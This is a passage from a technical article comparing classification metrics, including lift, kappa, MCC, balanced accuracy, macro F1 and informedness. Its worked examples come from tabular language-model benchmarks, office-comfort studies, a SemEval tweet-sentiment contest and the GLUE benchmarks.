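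Lift compares the model with the best guesser that ignores the input, which always predicts the most common class. Kappa compares it with one that guesses at random but predicts each class as often as the model does, and expresses the gain as a fraction of the largest possible gain. The published figures imply that this second guesser would score about 87.3% on space missions and 81.4% on Uber journeys. Tabula-8B beats it by about three points on both. On the Uber data, the model predicted the less common classes too often to match the accuracy of always predicting the most common one. This lowers its lift, whereas kappa compares it with a guesser that predicts the less common classes just as often.

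With two classes, the accuracy, the baseline and kappa determine the whole confusion matrix. Out of 1,000 rows in the bank-loans data, 81 belong to the rarer class. Tabula-8B predicted that class about 67 times, correctly about 13 times. A row it flagged was more than twice as likely as an average row to belong to the rarer class (19% against 8%), but still more likely not to. Flagging rows therefore lowered accuracy on average, as Finley's tornado forecasts did.

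Lift is practically zero on both the stroke and space-mission data, but it does not show how differently the model behaved on them. On the stroke data, kappa is also zero, which with two classes means that the model gave the same answer essentially every time. On the space missions, the model's answers varied and carried some information about the true class, but it lost about as many correct answers as it gained compared with always choosing the most common class.

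Kappa and lift can have opposite signs only when kappa is positive and lift is negative, because no blind guesser beats the majority baseline. In Gorla and Puduppully's results, all 12 datasets with negative kappa also have negative lift.

### How much room a dataset leaves

The highest possible lift is 1 minus the majority baseline. This is 75 points for a quartile task with a 25% baseline and 6.8 points for the Uber data, so part of the difference in lift between task types comes from their baselines. Quartile baselines range from 25% to 38% (for one food-app dataset), probably because many rows share the same value and have to fall in the same quarter. The three quartile datasets with the highest baselines are all among the five without positive lift.

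Dividing lift by its ceiling puts every dataset on a scale with the same maximum:

normalised lift = (accuracy − majority baseline) / (1 − majority baseline)

El-Yaniv and colleagues' prediction advantage is the fraction of errors that a model avoids compared with always guessing the most common class. On average, Tabula-8B gained 6.5 of the 43 points available on binary and categorical datasets, or 15%, and 35.6 of about 73 points on quartile datasets, or 49%. The quartile gain is five and a half times as large in points, but only about three times as large as a share of the points available. The larger possible gain on quartile datasets therefore explains some of the difference between task types, but far from all of it.

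Normalising can also reverse the order of individual datasets:

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Accuracy | Lift | Normalised lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email (binary) | 87.1% | 90.5% | +3.4 points | 0.26 |
| Time-series forecasting (quartile) | 25.3% | 36.5% | +11.2 points | 0.15 |
| Blood transfusion (binary) | 76.2% | 55.3% | −20.9 points | −0.88 |
| Uber journeys (categorical) | 93.2% | 84.5% | −8.7 points | −1.28 |

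Lift measures how many more answers the model gets right than it would by always guessing the most common class, and it is higher for the time-series result. The spam result has the higher normalised lift, which is the share of the possible improvement over that baseline that the model achieved.

The lowest possible normalised lift depends on the baseline. A model that gets everything wrong scores −0.33 on a dataset with a 25% baseline and −13.7 on one with a 93.2% baseline, so one bad result on a skewed dataset can greatly lower an average. A high baseline also magnifies small measurement errors. One point of accuracy changes normalised lift by 0.013 on the first dataset and 0.15 on the second.

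The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If the input leaves the answer partly uncertain, even the best possible model falls short of 1, and how far short varies between datasets. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, use a more modest reference point, the best of eight conventional methods on the same data:

(accuracy − majority baseline) / (accuracy of best conventional method − majority baseline)

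They gave Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in February 2026, the training and test rows in a single prompt. It had no tools, so it could not write a program to do the classification. Over 11 datasets it averaged 0.42 on this scale, less than halfway from the constant answer to the best conventional method. When they varied the number of columns, it did no better than the constant answer on most datasets once there were about 16 columns.

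This version depends on which methods are compared, and a stronger ninth method would lower every score. It also fails when no conventional method beats the constant answer, because the denominator is then zero or negative. Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped four datasets for that reason, including the Haberman data on breast cancer surgery, on which nine publications had reported success. They also dropped a blood-transfusion dataset that appears, under nearly the same name, in Gorla and Puduppully's collection. Tabula-8B's lift on it was −20.9 points, but if eight established methods could not beat the constant answer either, the highest realistic lift was close to zero.

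Garnelo and Czarnecki label these four datasets "nothing to learn", which is an overstatement. The signal in the three-class example is informative, yet it cannot raise accuracy above 70%. In one of the four datasets, the task is to predict whether the first player has won a game of tic-tac-toe, which anyone can tell from the finished board.

### What four examples reveal about class shares

Gorla and Puduppully take the commonest class from the test set itself, while Tabula-8B sees only four labelled rows. Four rows are a poor guide to class shares. Suppose a blind guesser sees four random examples, names the class that appears most often among them, and breaks ties at random. With fresh examples for each question, the guesser's expected accuracy is as follows:

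| True class shares | Majority baseline | Guesser with four examples |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 95% | 94.3% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 73.8% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 53.0% |
| 70/20/10 (the three-class example) | 70% | 61.8% |
| Four equal classes | 25% | 25% |

The majority baseline is about six to eight points higher than this guesser's score on moderately uneven data, and no higher on balanced quartiles. This widens the gap between task types. For example, in a dataset about customers leaving a telephone company, the most common class makes up 73.1% of cases and Tabula-8B scored 69.1%, a lift of −4 points. But a guesser with four examples would score about 64.9%, 4 points below the model.

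However, the model has more information than a guesser who sees only the labels of the four examples. It also receives the column names and the possible answers, and it may have learned from its earlier training that most people in a health survey have not had a stroke.

The fair baseline depends on the use. A company with thousands of past records knows which outcome is most common, and has no reason to adopt a model that does worse than always predicting it. Someone with only four labelled rows can't be sure which class is most common, so the guesser with four examples is the better comparison. Gardner and colleagues' comparison at equal numbers of shots fits the second case, since XGBoost and TabPFN worked from the same few examples. It doesn't show that any of the three models would beat always predicting the most common class in the full data.

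Another solution is balanced accuracy, which gives the majority baseline and the guesser with four examples the same score. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (Kang, Ram and colleagues, 2026) uses balanced accuracy as its main measure to compare several methods, including Tabula-8B, because uneven classes distort results when there are few examples.

More examples also help. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) describes a later language model for tables that receives 50 examples. When the class shares are 70/20/10, that is enough to identify the most common class almost every time. The model's accuracy on uneven data is reportedly close to that of a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, and the model does not default to predicting the most common class.

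### Warmer, cooler or no change

The same questions arise in a study of office temperatures with three classes and examples grouped by person. In 2023 Quintana and colleagues proposed "cohort comfort models", which predict whether someone would prefer to be warmer, cooler or as they are. They use data from similar people, so engineers don't first have to collect dozens of answers from that person. "Cold-start" models match people by questionnaires about personality and life satisfaction, and "warm-start" models by their answers about temperature. The warm-start models had median micro F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.72. Micro F1 equals accuracy when each example has exactly one class.

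Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, repeated the work on one of the original datasets, with 20 people in Singapore, and on a new one with 72 people. They added the missing baselines, choosing the commonest answer from training data. They also report macro F1, which averages over the three classes a score that combines recall with precision (the fraction of a class's predictions that are right). These are the medians over the people in Singapore:

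| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the person's own answers | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| The person's commonest answer | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Best warm-start cohort model | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Commonest answer among other people | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Random guess based on ten of the person's answers | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Best cold-start cohort model | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| General model trained on everyone else | 0.52 | 0.28 |

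Only the personal model was more accurate than always predicting each person's most common answer, by about four points. A new occupant has no history, so it is fairer to compare the cold-start models with the most common answer among other people, but they were less accurate than that too. The warm-start model beat this second baseline by five points. However, Hirsch and colleagues used the correct cohort for each person, which depends on how that person answers, so the model had indirect access to personal habits. In the new dataset, all the methods had median accuracies between 0.71 and 0.78, and the personal model had the highest.

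Hirsch and colleagues conclude that the cohort models' inputs add nothing useful because a random guesser gets a higher macro F1. That doesn't follow, because guessers that ignore the inputs can differ in macro F1. If three classes make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the data, guessing in proportion to those shares scores about 0.33, while always guessing the most common class scores 0.27. A model that favours the most common class can therefore score lower than a random guesser even if its inputs are informative.

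The confusion matrix gives better evidence, at least for the general model. The correct answer was "no change" in 2,620 of 4,620 cases, so the pooled majority baseline is 56.7%, and the model scored 46.9%. Its recall was 63.1% for "no change", 29.3% for "warmer" and 1.5% for "cooler". Its balanced accuracy is therefore 31.3%, slightly below the 33.3% expected from guessing blindly, so the low accuracy doesn't conceal a useful signal here.

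The recall of 1.5% is probably so low because one participant gave most of the "cooler" answers. There were only 264 such answers, and this participant answered "cooler" 97% of the time. With 231 answers from each person, about 224 of the 264 probably came from that participant. Hirsch and colleagues tested the general model on each person after training it on the other 19, so when they tested it on this participant, fewer than 1% of its training answers were "cooler". Austin and colleagues described the same leave-one-out problem with a single example left out instead of a whole person.

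Another participant answered "no change" 225 times out of 231. The personal model predicted 224 of the answers correctly, an accuracy of 97.0%, but missed all six that were not "no change". Always predicting "no change" would have been correct 225 times, one more than the model.

The largest improvements also came from people with such fixed preferences. Quintana and colleagues reported each person's gain as a percentage of the general model's accuracy for that person. When Hirsch and colleagues repeated this calculation, a few gains exceeded 500% and the largest were around 3,500%, because the general model was almost always wrong about those people. For example, a rise in accuracy from 2.6% to 95% is a gain of about 3,550%. The median gain for the best cohort models was about 8% in the Singapore data and close to zero in the new dataset.

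## A tweet-sentiment contest scored by balanced accuracy, macro F1, kappa and the Matthews coefficient

In the office-temperature study, accuracy and macro F1 ranked the same guessers in different orders. In a contest, this difference can decide who wins. SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests, included a task in 2017 in which programs labelled English tweets as positive, neutral or negative. The task drew 38 teams (Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov, 2017, *SemEval-2017 Task 4*). Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, rescored 37 of the systems with other measures.

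The training tweets came from earlier years' contests, and the test tweets covered new topics. The class shares differed considerably:

| Class | Training tweets | Share | Test tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 19,902 | 39.5% | 2,375 | 19.3% |
| Neutral | 22,591 | 44.9% | 5,937 | 48.3% |
| Negative | 7,840 | 15.6% | 3,972 | 32.3% |

On the test tweets, uniform chance is 33.3%, proportional chance is 37.6% and the majority baseline is 48.3%.

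Before 2017, the organisers ranked systems by F1 averaged over the positive and negative classes only. On that measure, a system that always answers "negative" scores 0.244, one that always answers "positive" scores 0.162, and one that always answers "neutral" scores 0. In 2017 the organisers switched to balanced accuracy, which gives all three systems 0.333, and kept accuracy and the old F1 score as secondary measures.

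The switch made a large difference to some teams. UCSC-NLP ranked 10th by balanced accuracy (64.2%) but 30th by accuracy (56.5%). SSN_MLRG1 classified 43.9% of tweets correctly, 4.4 points less than always answering "neutral". Its balanced accuracy, however, was 43.1%, almost ten points above that of any blind guess. Like the signal in the three-class example, its answers carried information that accuracy did not reveal. Three more systems were less accurate than always answering "neutral", with balanced accuracies between 33.5% and 34.0%, barely better than guessing.

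The effect was even stronger in a related task with a five-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers measured how many steps each answer was from the truth, averaged this error within each class, and then averaged over the classes. The winner had an error of 0.481, against 1.200 for always answering "neutral". But half of the tweets were neutral, and when the error was averaged over all tweets instead, the winner's was 0.554, worse than the 0.525 for always answering "neutral". Only two of the 15 teams did better than always answering "neutral" on this average.

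### Two winners and a more even rival

The systems DataStories and BB_twtr, which Opitz labels A and B, tied for first place in the three-class task. NNEMBs, labelled E, came fifth but had the highest accuracy.

| System | Recall, negative | Recall, neutral | Recall, positive | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.9% | 51.2% | 70.2% | 68.1% | 65.1% | 16.8 points |
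| B | 87.8% | 51.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 65.8% | 17.5 points |
| E | 69.8% | 64.0% | 66.8% | 66.9% | 66.4% | 18.1 points |

A and B won by recognising negative tweets, but missed almost half of the neutral ones. Balanced accuracy gives each class a third of the weight, whereas accuracy gives the neutral class 48%.

Opitz argues that E could be better for someone who doesn't know which class shares to expect. If the recalls stay the same, E's accuracy must lie between its lowest and highest recall, 64.0% and 69.8%, whatever the shares, while B's could range from 51.4% to 87.8%. With the class shares of the training tweets, E would score about 66%, A 64% and B 63%.

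But B would have been more accurate than E if negative tweets had made up slightly more than 34.4% of the test set instead of 32.3%, with the rest split between neutral and positive in the same ratio. E's 0.6-point lead could also be luck, because the choice of tweets alone gives each system's accuracy a standard error of about 0.4 points.

Opitz also counted citations as a rough guide to the systems' popularity. A had 555 and B had 271, although they tied and B did better on most other measures. None of the next six had more than 30. Opitz speculates that readers favour whichever system is listed first in the table, but one pair of papers is weak evidence, since citations depend on many other things.

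### Two scores called macro F1

The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its recall and its precision (the fraction of the class's predictions that are right), so it is low if either is low:

F1ₖ = 2 × precisionₖ × recallₖ / (precisionₖ + recallₖ) = 2 × correctₖ / (trueₖ + predictedₖ)

Here correctₖ is the number of correct answers in class k, trueₖ is the number of examples in class k, and predictedₖ is the number of predictions of class k. Macro F1 is the plain average of the K class scores. In the three-class example, following the signal gives F1 scores of 0.71, 0.50 and 0.35, so macro F1 is 0.52. Always answering "class 1" gives 0.82, 0 and 0, so macro F1 is 0.27.

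Some researchers use the same name for a different calculation. They average the precisions, average the recalls, and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the signal, this gives 0.56 instead of 0.52. The gap can be much larger, and Opitz cites a proof that it can reach 0.5. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples belong to a rare class. A classifier finds all ten, but also assigns 980 of the other 990 examples to the rare class:

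| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare class | 1% | 100% | 0.02 |
| Common class | 100% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Average | 50.5% | 50.5% | 0.02 |

The classifier is right 2% of the time. Its macro F1 is 0.02 under the usual definition and 0.505 under the other one.

Opitz quotes a team in a 2023 SemEval task that trained and tuned its system without knowing that the organisers calculated macro F1 from average precision and recall. In the tweet contest, B and E tie at 66.0 out of 100 under the usual version, ahead of A at 65.4. Under the other version, B leads with 67.8, followed by A with 66.8 and E with 66.1.

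Blind guesses can differ in macro F1 under the usual definition, as in the office-temperature study, but their macro F1 is at most 1/K. If a guesser names class k with probability qₖ, the expected precision is pₖ and the expected recall is qₖ, so the F1 score of class k is their harmonic mean. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary average, (pₖ + qₖ)/2, and these averages add up to 1 over the K classes, so their mean is 1/K. A blind guesser reaches that limit only by guessing in proportion to the class shares. In the three-class example, guessing evenly scores 0.29, and always naming the rarest class scores 0.06.

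### Kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how far two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. For a classifier, it compares the accuracy with the agreement expected by chance:

expected agreement = p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … = Σ pₖbₖ

kappa = (accuracy − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where pₖ is the true share of class k and bₖ is the share of examples that the classifier assigns to it. In the three-class example, following the signal gives predicted shares of 48%, 28% and 24%. The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.416, so kappa is (0.6 − 0.416) / (1 − 0.416) = 0.32.

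The multi-class Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) has the same numerator but a different denominator:

MCC = (accuracy − expected agreement) / √[(1 − Σ pₖ²)(1 − Σ bₖ²)]

The signal's Matthews coefficient is 0.184 / √(0.46 × 0.634) = 0.34. With two classes, the coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the true and predicted labels, each coded as 0 or 1.

A classifier that always answers "class 1" has an accuracy of 0.70 and an expected agreement of 0.70, so its kappa is 0. Its MCC is 0/0, which researchers set to 0 by convention.

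Kappa and MCC always have the same sign, and MCC is at least as far from zero. The square root in MCC's denominator is at most the average of 1 − Σ pₖ² and 1 − Σ bₖ². That average is smaller than kappa's denominator by half of Σ (pₖ − bₖ)², which is zero only if the true and predicted shares are the same.

This difference affects how A and E rank. E has a kappa and an MCC of 0.470, so its predicted shares must be close to the true ones. A has a kappa of 0.465 and an MCC of 0.480, which puts it behind E on kappa but ahead on MCC. B is ahead of both on each measure, with a kappa of 0.473 and an MCC of 0.492.

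### Five properties

Opitz compares the measures by five properties:

1. **Monotonicity.** Adding a correct answer never lowers the score, and adding an error never raises it.
2. **Class sensitivity.** Correct answers, or errors, can count differently depending on the class.
3. **Class decomposability.** The score is an unweighted mean of one score per class.
4. **Prevalence invariance.** The score stays the same when the class shares change and the error rates within each class do not.
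5. **Chance correction.** The number of classes alone determines a limit that no blind guess can exceed on average. The correction is strict if all blind guesses get the same score, and complete if that score is also the same for any number of classes.

| Measure | Monotone | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No | No | No | No |
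| Balanced accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strictly, at 1/K |
| Macro precision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strictly, at 1/K |
| Macro F1 (average of class scores) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Upper limit of 1/K |
| Macro F1 (from averages) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Strictly, at 1/K |
| F1 weighted by class share | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kappa | No | Yes | No | No | Completely, at 0 |
| MCC | No | Yes | No | No | Completely, at 0 |

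The entries for macro precision and the second macro F1 apply only to a guesser that names every class at least sometimes. If the guesser always answers "class 1", the precision of the other classes is undefined. If those undefined precisions count as zero, macro precision in the three-class example is 0.23, not 0.33.

The meaning of "chance-corrected" also varies between papers. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* lists balanced accuracy among the measures that do not allow chance correction, presumably because a blind guess scores 1/K rather than 0.

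An error can raise kappa and MCC. Suppose a classifier has labeled all 100 examples in the three-class problem as class 1, and then labels a new example from class 2 as class 3. Kappa rises from 0 to 0.02 and MCC from 0 to 0.06. A second mistake of the same kind raises them to 0.04 and 0.09. This is somewhat reasonable, since the classifier has now separated two examples outside class 1 from the examples inside it, but it doesn't help someone who cares only about correct labels.

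Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the recalls, has all five properties, but so do their geometric and harmonic means, which penalise a classifier more for neglecting a class. By the harmonic mean, E scores 66.8, A 65.4 and B 65.0, while a classifier that always predicts the same class scores 0.

### Equalising the class shares

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy that a classifier would have if all classes were equally common and its error rates within each class stayed the same. To see this, give every example in class k a weight of 1/(K × pₖ). Each class then has a total share of pₖ × 1/(K × pₖ) = 1/K. The weights multiply the correct answers and the total for a class by the same factor, so its recall doesn't change. In the weighted average of recalls that gives accuracy, all the weights are now 1/K:

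accuracy after equalising = (recall₁ + recall₂ + … + recall_K) / K = balanced accuracy

The expected agreement also becomes simple. Every true share is 1/K and the predicted shares add up to 1, so the sum Σ pₖbₖ is 1/K whatever the classifier's predictions. Kappa therefore becomes

kappa after equalising = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

This is the rescaled balanced accuracy from the brain-decoding study and the rain forecasts, and for two classes it equals informedness. MCC does not reduce to balanced accuracy in the same way, because its denominator still depends on how often the classifier predicts each class. After equalising, A and B have almost the same kappa (0.521 and 0.522), but B has a higher MCC (0.531 versus 0.526).

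Without this step, kappa and MCC depend on the class shares. The table shows what happens to the signal in the three-class example, which is always right 60% of the time in each class:

| Class shares | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Kappa | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 70/20/10 | 60% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 90/5/5 | 60% | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The signal is equally reliable in all three rows, but kappa falls from 0.40 to 0.16. Chance correction gives blind guessing the same score on every dataset, but it doesn't make the scores of informative classifiers comparable between datasets. A classifier with a kappa of 0.3 on one dataset can be better than one with a kappa of 0.4 on another.

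Equalising also has a drawback, because it replaces the real class shares with artificial ones. Someone who will use a classifier on tweets that are half neutral has good reason to care how it performs on that mixture. Opitz therefore recommends reporting both accuracy and balanced accuracy and, if there are only a few classes, the recall of each.

### The dispute over the best measure

Chicco and Jurman concluded in 2020, according to Opitz, that all scientific communities should prefer MCC to accuracy and F1 for problems with two classes. The main argument for MCC is that it is high only if precision and recall are both high in every class, while balanced accuracy ignores precision.

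Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, illustrate the difference with two confusion matrices, which can be read as two screening tests for a rare disease:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased people found | 100 of 101 | 10 of 11 |
| Healthy people flagged | 100 of 10,100 | 100 of 10,100 |
| Precision | 50% | 9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| MCC | 0.70 | 0.29 |
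| Normalised expected cost | 1.0 | 9.2 |

When all errors are equally bad, normalised expected cost is the number of errors divided by the number the best constant answer would make. It equals 1 minus the normalised lift. By this measure, the first test is no better than declaring everyone healthy, and the second makes nine times as many errors. But both tests have nearly perfect balanced accuracy. Maier-Hein and colleagues find the MCC values the most intuitive, because more than 90% of the biopsies prompted by the second test would be unnecessary.

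The example also shows a weakness of MCC, which depends on how common the disease is. Both tests flag the same fraction of healthy people, and they differ only slightly in the fraction of diseased people they find. If the second test had the first one's recall, its MCC would be about 0.31, so almost all of the fall from 0.70 to 0.29 comes from the disease being rarer. The second test finds ten cases but leads to 100 needless biopsies, so using it is worthwhile if finding one case matters more than avoiding ten needless biopsies. None of the scores in the table, including MCC, takes that judgment into account.

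Kappa has more critics. Delgado and Tibau say in the title of a 2019 paper that researchers should avoid it as a performance measure in classification, and Opitz reports that the two favour MCC. Maier-Hein and colleagues object that Cohen designed kappa for two raters of equal standing, whereas a classifier is compared with labels that are supposed to be correct. The guesser that kappa uses for comparison can also be easy to beat. In the three-class example it scores 41.6%, while always answering "class 1" scores 70%.

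Opitz finds kappa slightly easier to interpret than MCC. Kappa's denominator is the largest possible gain over chance guessing, but the square root in MCC has no such simple meaning and tends to favour classifiers with uneven predictions.

### An impossibility theorem

Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2021), show that no measure can have every desirable property. They prove that for two classes, no measure can satisfy all three of these conditions:

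- **Monotonicity.** Correcting an error raises the score.
- **Constant baseline.** Random labels get the same expected score however many examples they assign to each class.
- **Distance.** The shortfall from a perfect score behaves like a distance. In particular it is symmetric, and going from one labelling to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.

The proof uses a dataset of n examples, only one of which is positive. Let x be the distance from the true labels to a labelling with one positive, which is wrong. Let y be the distance to a labelling with two positives, one of them correct, and z the distance to a labelling with two positives, both wrong.

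A random labelling with one positive is perfect with probability 1/n and otherwise lies at distance x. A random labelling with two positives lies at distance y with probability 2/n and otherwise at distance z. A constant baseline requires the two averages to be equal, so after multiplying by n

(n − 1)x = 2y + (n − 2)z

Two labellings with a single positive each, in different places, are x apart, and each is y from a third labelling that marks both places as positive, so x is at most 2y. Replacing 2y by x in the equation gives (n − 1)x ≥ x + (n − 2)z, and therefore x ≥ z. But a labelling with two wrong positives has one more error than a labelling with one, so monotonicity requires z > x, and the three conditions contradict each other.

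Gösgens and colleagues suggest dropping the distance condition unless an application needs it. They then recommend MCC for two classes. For more than two, they propose symmetric balanced accuracy, the average of balanced accuracy and macro precision, because MCC and kappa are no longer monotone. For the signal in the three-class example, this average is (0.60 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.56.

This recommendation conflicts with Opitz's analysis, mainly because Gösgens and colleagues value symmetry, while Opitz values prevalence invariance. A metric is symmetric if swapping the true and predicted labels leaves the score unchanged. Balanced accuracy is not symmetric because it uses recall but not precision. Symmetric balanced accuracy is not prevalence-invariant because precision depends on the class shares. Symmetry makes sense for comparing two annotators, but it is harder to justify when one set of labels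 is the truth and the other a prediction. Maier-Hein and colleagues raise this objection to kappa.

The choice of measure can change which of two models ranks higher. Gösgens and colleagues compared six versions of a rain-forecasting model at the Russian company Yandex that differed only in the probability threshold for forecasting rain. Accuracy and balanced accuracy disagreed in 96.5% of comparisons, because accuracy favoured high thresholds and balanced accuracy low ones. Kappa and MCC disagreed in only 6.7%.

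They also ranked seven programs that sort film-review sentences into five levels of sentiment. The same program came first on every measure, but the one that came second by accuracy was fourth by balanced accuracy and kappa, and fifth by macro F1. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in which all classes are equally common, the measures agreed much more closely.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

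Maier-Hein and colleagues don't recommend a single measure for every problem. Their consortium of 73 specialists, mostly in biomedical image analysis, agreed on a set of questions that lead to a choice. One of the options is expected cost, which lets the user decide how bad each kind of error is:

expected cost = Σ pᵢ × rᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ

The sum runs over every true class i and predicted class j, where rᵢⱼ is the fraction of class i that the classifier labels as j, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of doing so. When correct answers cost nothing, expected cost is 1 minus accuracy if every error costs 1, and 1 minus balanced accuracy if an error in class i costs 1/(K × pᵢ).

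The advice for a single score over all classes comes down to this:

| Situation | Recommended measure |
|---|---|
| Some errors are worse than others, and the costs are known | Expected cost |
| Errors are equally bad, the test set has realistic class shares, and common classes should count more | Accuracy |
| The test set has unrealistic class shares, and all classes should count equally | Balanced accuracy |
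| The test set has unrealistic class shares, but the real ones are known and should set the weights | Expected cost with the real shares |
| The test set has realistic class shares, but the score should compensate for imbalance | Balanced accuracy, MCC or normalised expected cost |

In the last case, MCC is the natural choice for someone who also wants high precision. The consortium also recommends publishing the whole confusion matrix and checking each class separately, because a single score can hide a failure in one class.

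Maier-Hein and colleagues based these recommendations on expert agreement. They note that no method exists for showing quantitatively that one set of measures is better than another, so they surveyed the consortium repeatedly and required more than 75% agreement.

The advice supports the organisers' choice of balanced accuracy for the tweet contest. Negative tweets made up 15.6% of the training set and 32.3% of the test set, so neither set is a reliable guide to the class shares in a future user's tweets. Balanced accuracy avoids choosing between them. A company that knows the class shares of its own tweets can do better by using them to calculate the expected cost, and if few of its tweets are negative, it should prefer E to either winner.

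### How contest organisers justify their choice

The 2017 organisers gave a formula for balanced accuracy and explained why they used it. Opitz examined papers describing 42 SemEval classification tasks from about the last five years and found that this is unusual. Only ten gave a formula for their measure. Thirty-one offered no argument for it or just a stock phrase such as "as is standard", and six gave a weak argument, typically that the classes were imbalanced. That leaves five with a sensible argument. (Opitz gives this last figure as 10.9%, but five out of 42 is 11.9%, and no whole number of papers gives 10.9%.)

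Macro F1 was the most common measure in these contests, and when organisers gave no formula, it was sometimes impossible to tell which version they had used. MCC has a similar problem. In *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025) note that researchers also use versions that average over classes or pool them, without defining them clearly. Tamura and colleagues define these versions and give methods for calculating confidence intervals.

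Some papers avoid the ambiguity by reporting several measures with their formulas. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) does this for accuracy, balanced accuracy, macro F1, kappa and MCC, and emphasises balanced accuracy and macro F1 so that common vegetation types don't dominate the result. Opitz suggests that contest organisers could also name several winners when they have no strong case for a single measure. In 2017 that might have added system E to the two that tied for first place.

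## The GLUE language tests and two different guessing baselines

Benchmarks that combine several tasks often combine several measures too, so the same blind guess can earn very different scores. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020) lists the scores for always giving the most common answer on GLUE, a set of nine English-language tests released in 2018. This strategy scores 0.00 on CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is acceptable English, and 0.68 on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The scores differ because CoLA is measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and MRPC by accuracy; the class shares are almost identical, at about 69/31 and 68/32. The average over all nine tests is 0.42.

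Such an average can make a weak model look better than it is. Prasanna and colleagues took BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reset its weights to random values, removed part of the network and trained what was left. The resulting model averaged 0.52, and they write that it still beats the majority baseline, although it did so on only five of the nine tests.

*We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (Vickers, Monti and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting informedness for every task and tests it on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT from 2019. Far stronger models have long since replaced DistilBERT, so the results are now useful mainly for what they show about the measures.

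### Informedness with more than two classes

For two classes, informedness is Peirce's score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Vickers and colleagues take the multi-class version from Powers, who treats each class in turn as the event and lumps all the others together:

Jₖ = recallₖ − false-alarm rateₖ

informedness = b₁J₁ + b₂J₂ + … = Σ bₖJₖ

The false-alarm rate for class k is the fraction of examples outside class k that the classifier assigns to class k, and bₖ is the fraction of all examples that the classifier assigns to class k. Each assignment to class k can be treated as a bet that wins 1/pₖ if it is right and loses 1/(1 − pₖ) if it is wrong. Jₖ is the average result of these bets multiplied by bₖ. A blind guesser who names class k with probability qₖ has a recall and a false-alarm rate that both equal qₖ, so every Jₖ is 0.

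(The formula in Vickers and colleagues' paper swaps the true and predicted classes. Taken literally, it gives a perfect score to anyone who always names the same class. Powers also prints a second version with the true shares pₖ as weights, which makes no difference for two classes but does for more.)

Vickers and colleagues say that informedness allows comparisons between tasks without any correction for class shares. The page for Powers's own software, MathWorks' *5648 bm cm*, likewise describes it as stable when the class shares change. With two classes that is true. With three, the false-alarm rate for class 1 is

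(p₂r₂₁ + p₃r₃₁) / (p₂ + p₃)

where rᵢ₁ is the fraction of class i that the classifier labels as class 1. Unless r₂₁ and r₃₁ are equal, the result depends on the mix of classes 2 and 3.

The signal in the three-class example hides this problem, because its two wrong readings are equally likely. Its informedness is 0.40 whatever the shares. But take the classifier that finds all of class 2 and calls everything else class 1, and swap the shares of the two smaller classes:

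| Class shares | J₁ | J₂ | J₃ | Informedness | Rescaled balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 70/10/20 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The classifier treats each class exactly as before, but all its false alarms for class 1 come from class 3, which now makes up two thirds of the examples outside class 1 instead of one third. Powers acknowledges that changing the class shares can change the return on the bets, and says that in practice one normally assumes they are fixed.

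### Which guesser did they use?

Vickers and colleagues compare DistilBERT with a "random guess", which they describe in one place as choosing the most common class in the training data and in another as sampling classes in proportion to their frequency.

The class shares show that the guesser sampled labels in proportion to their frequency rather than always naming the larger class. GLUE's test labels are secret, so researchers usually report results on a separate development set, and *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists the class shares for most of these sets. On CoLA they are 30.9% and 69.1%. Always naming the larger class would score 69.1%, while sampling by share would score 0.309² + 0.691² = 57.3% on average. The published figure is 58.1%. On MRPC the two methods would score 68.4% and 56.8%, and the published figure is 56.7%. The guesser's informedness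 is also consistent with sampling. It ranges from −1.1 to 2.8 (on a scale where perfection is 100), whereas a constant answer would always score exactly 0.

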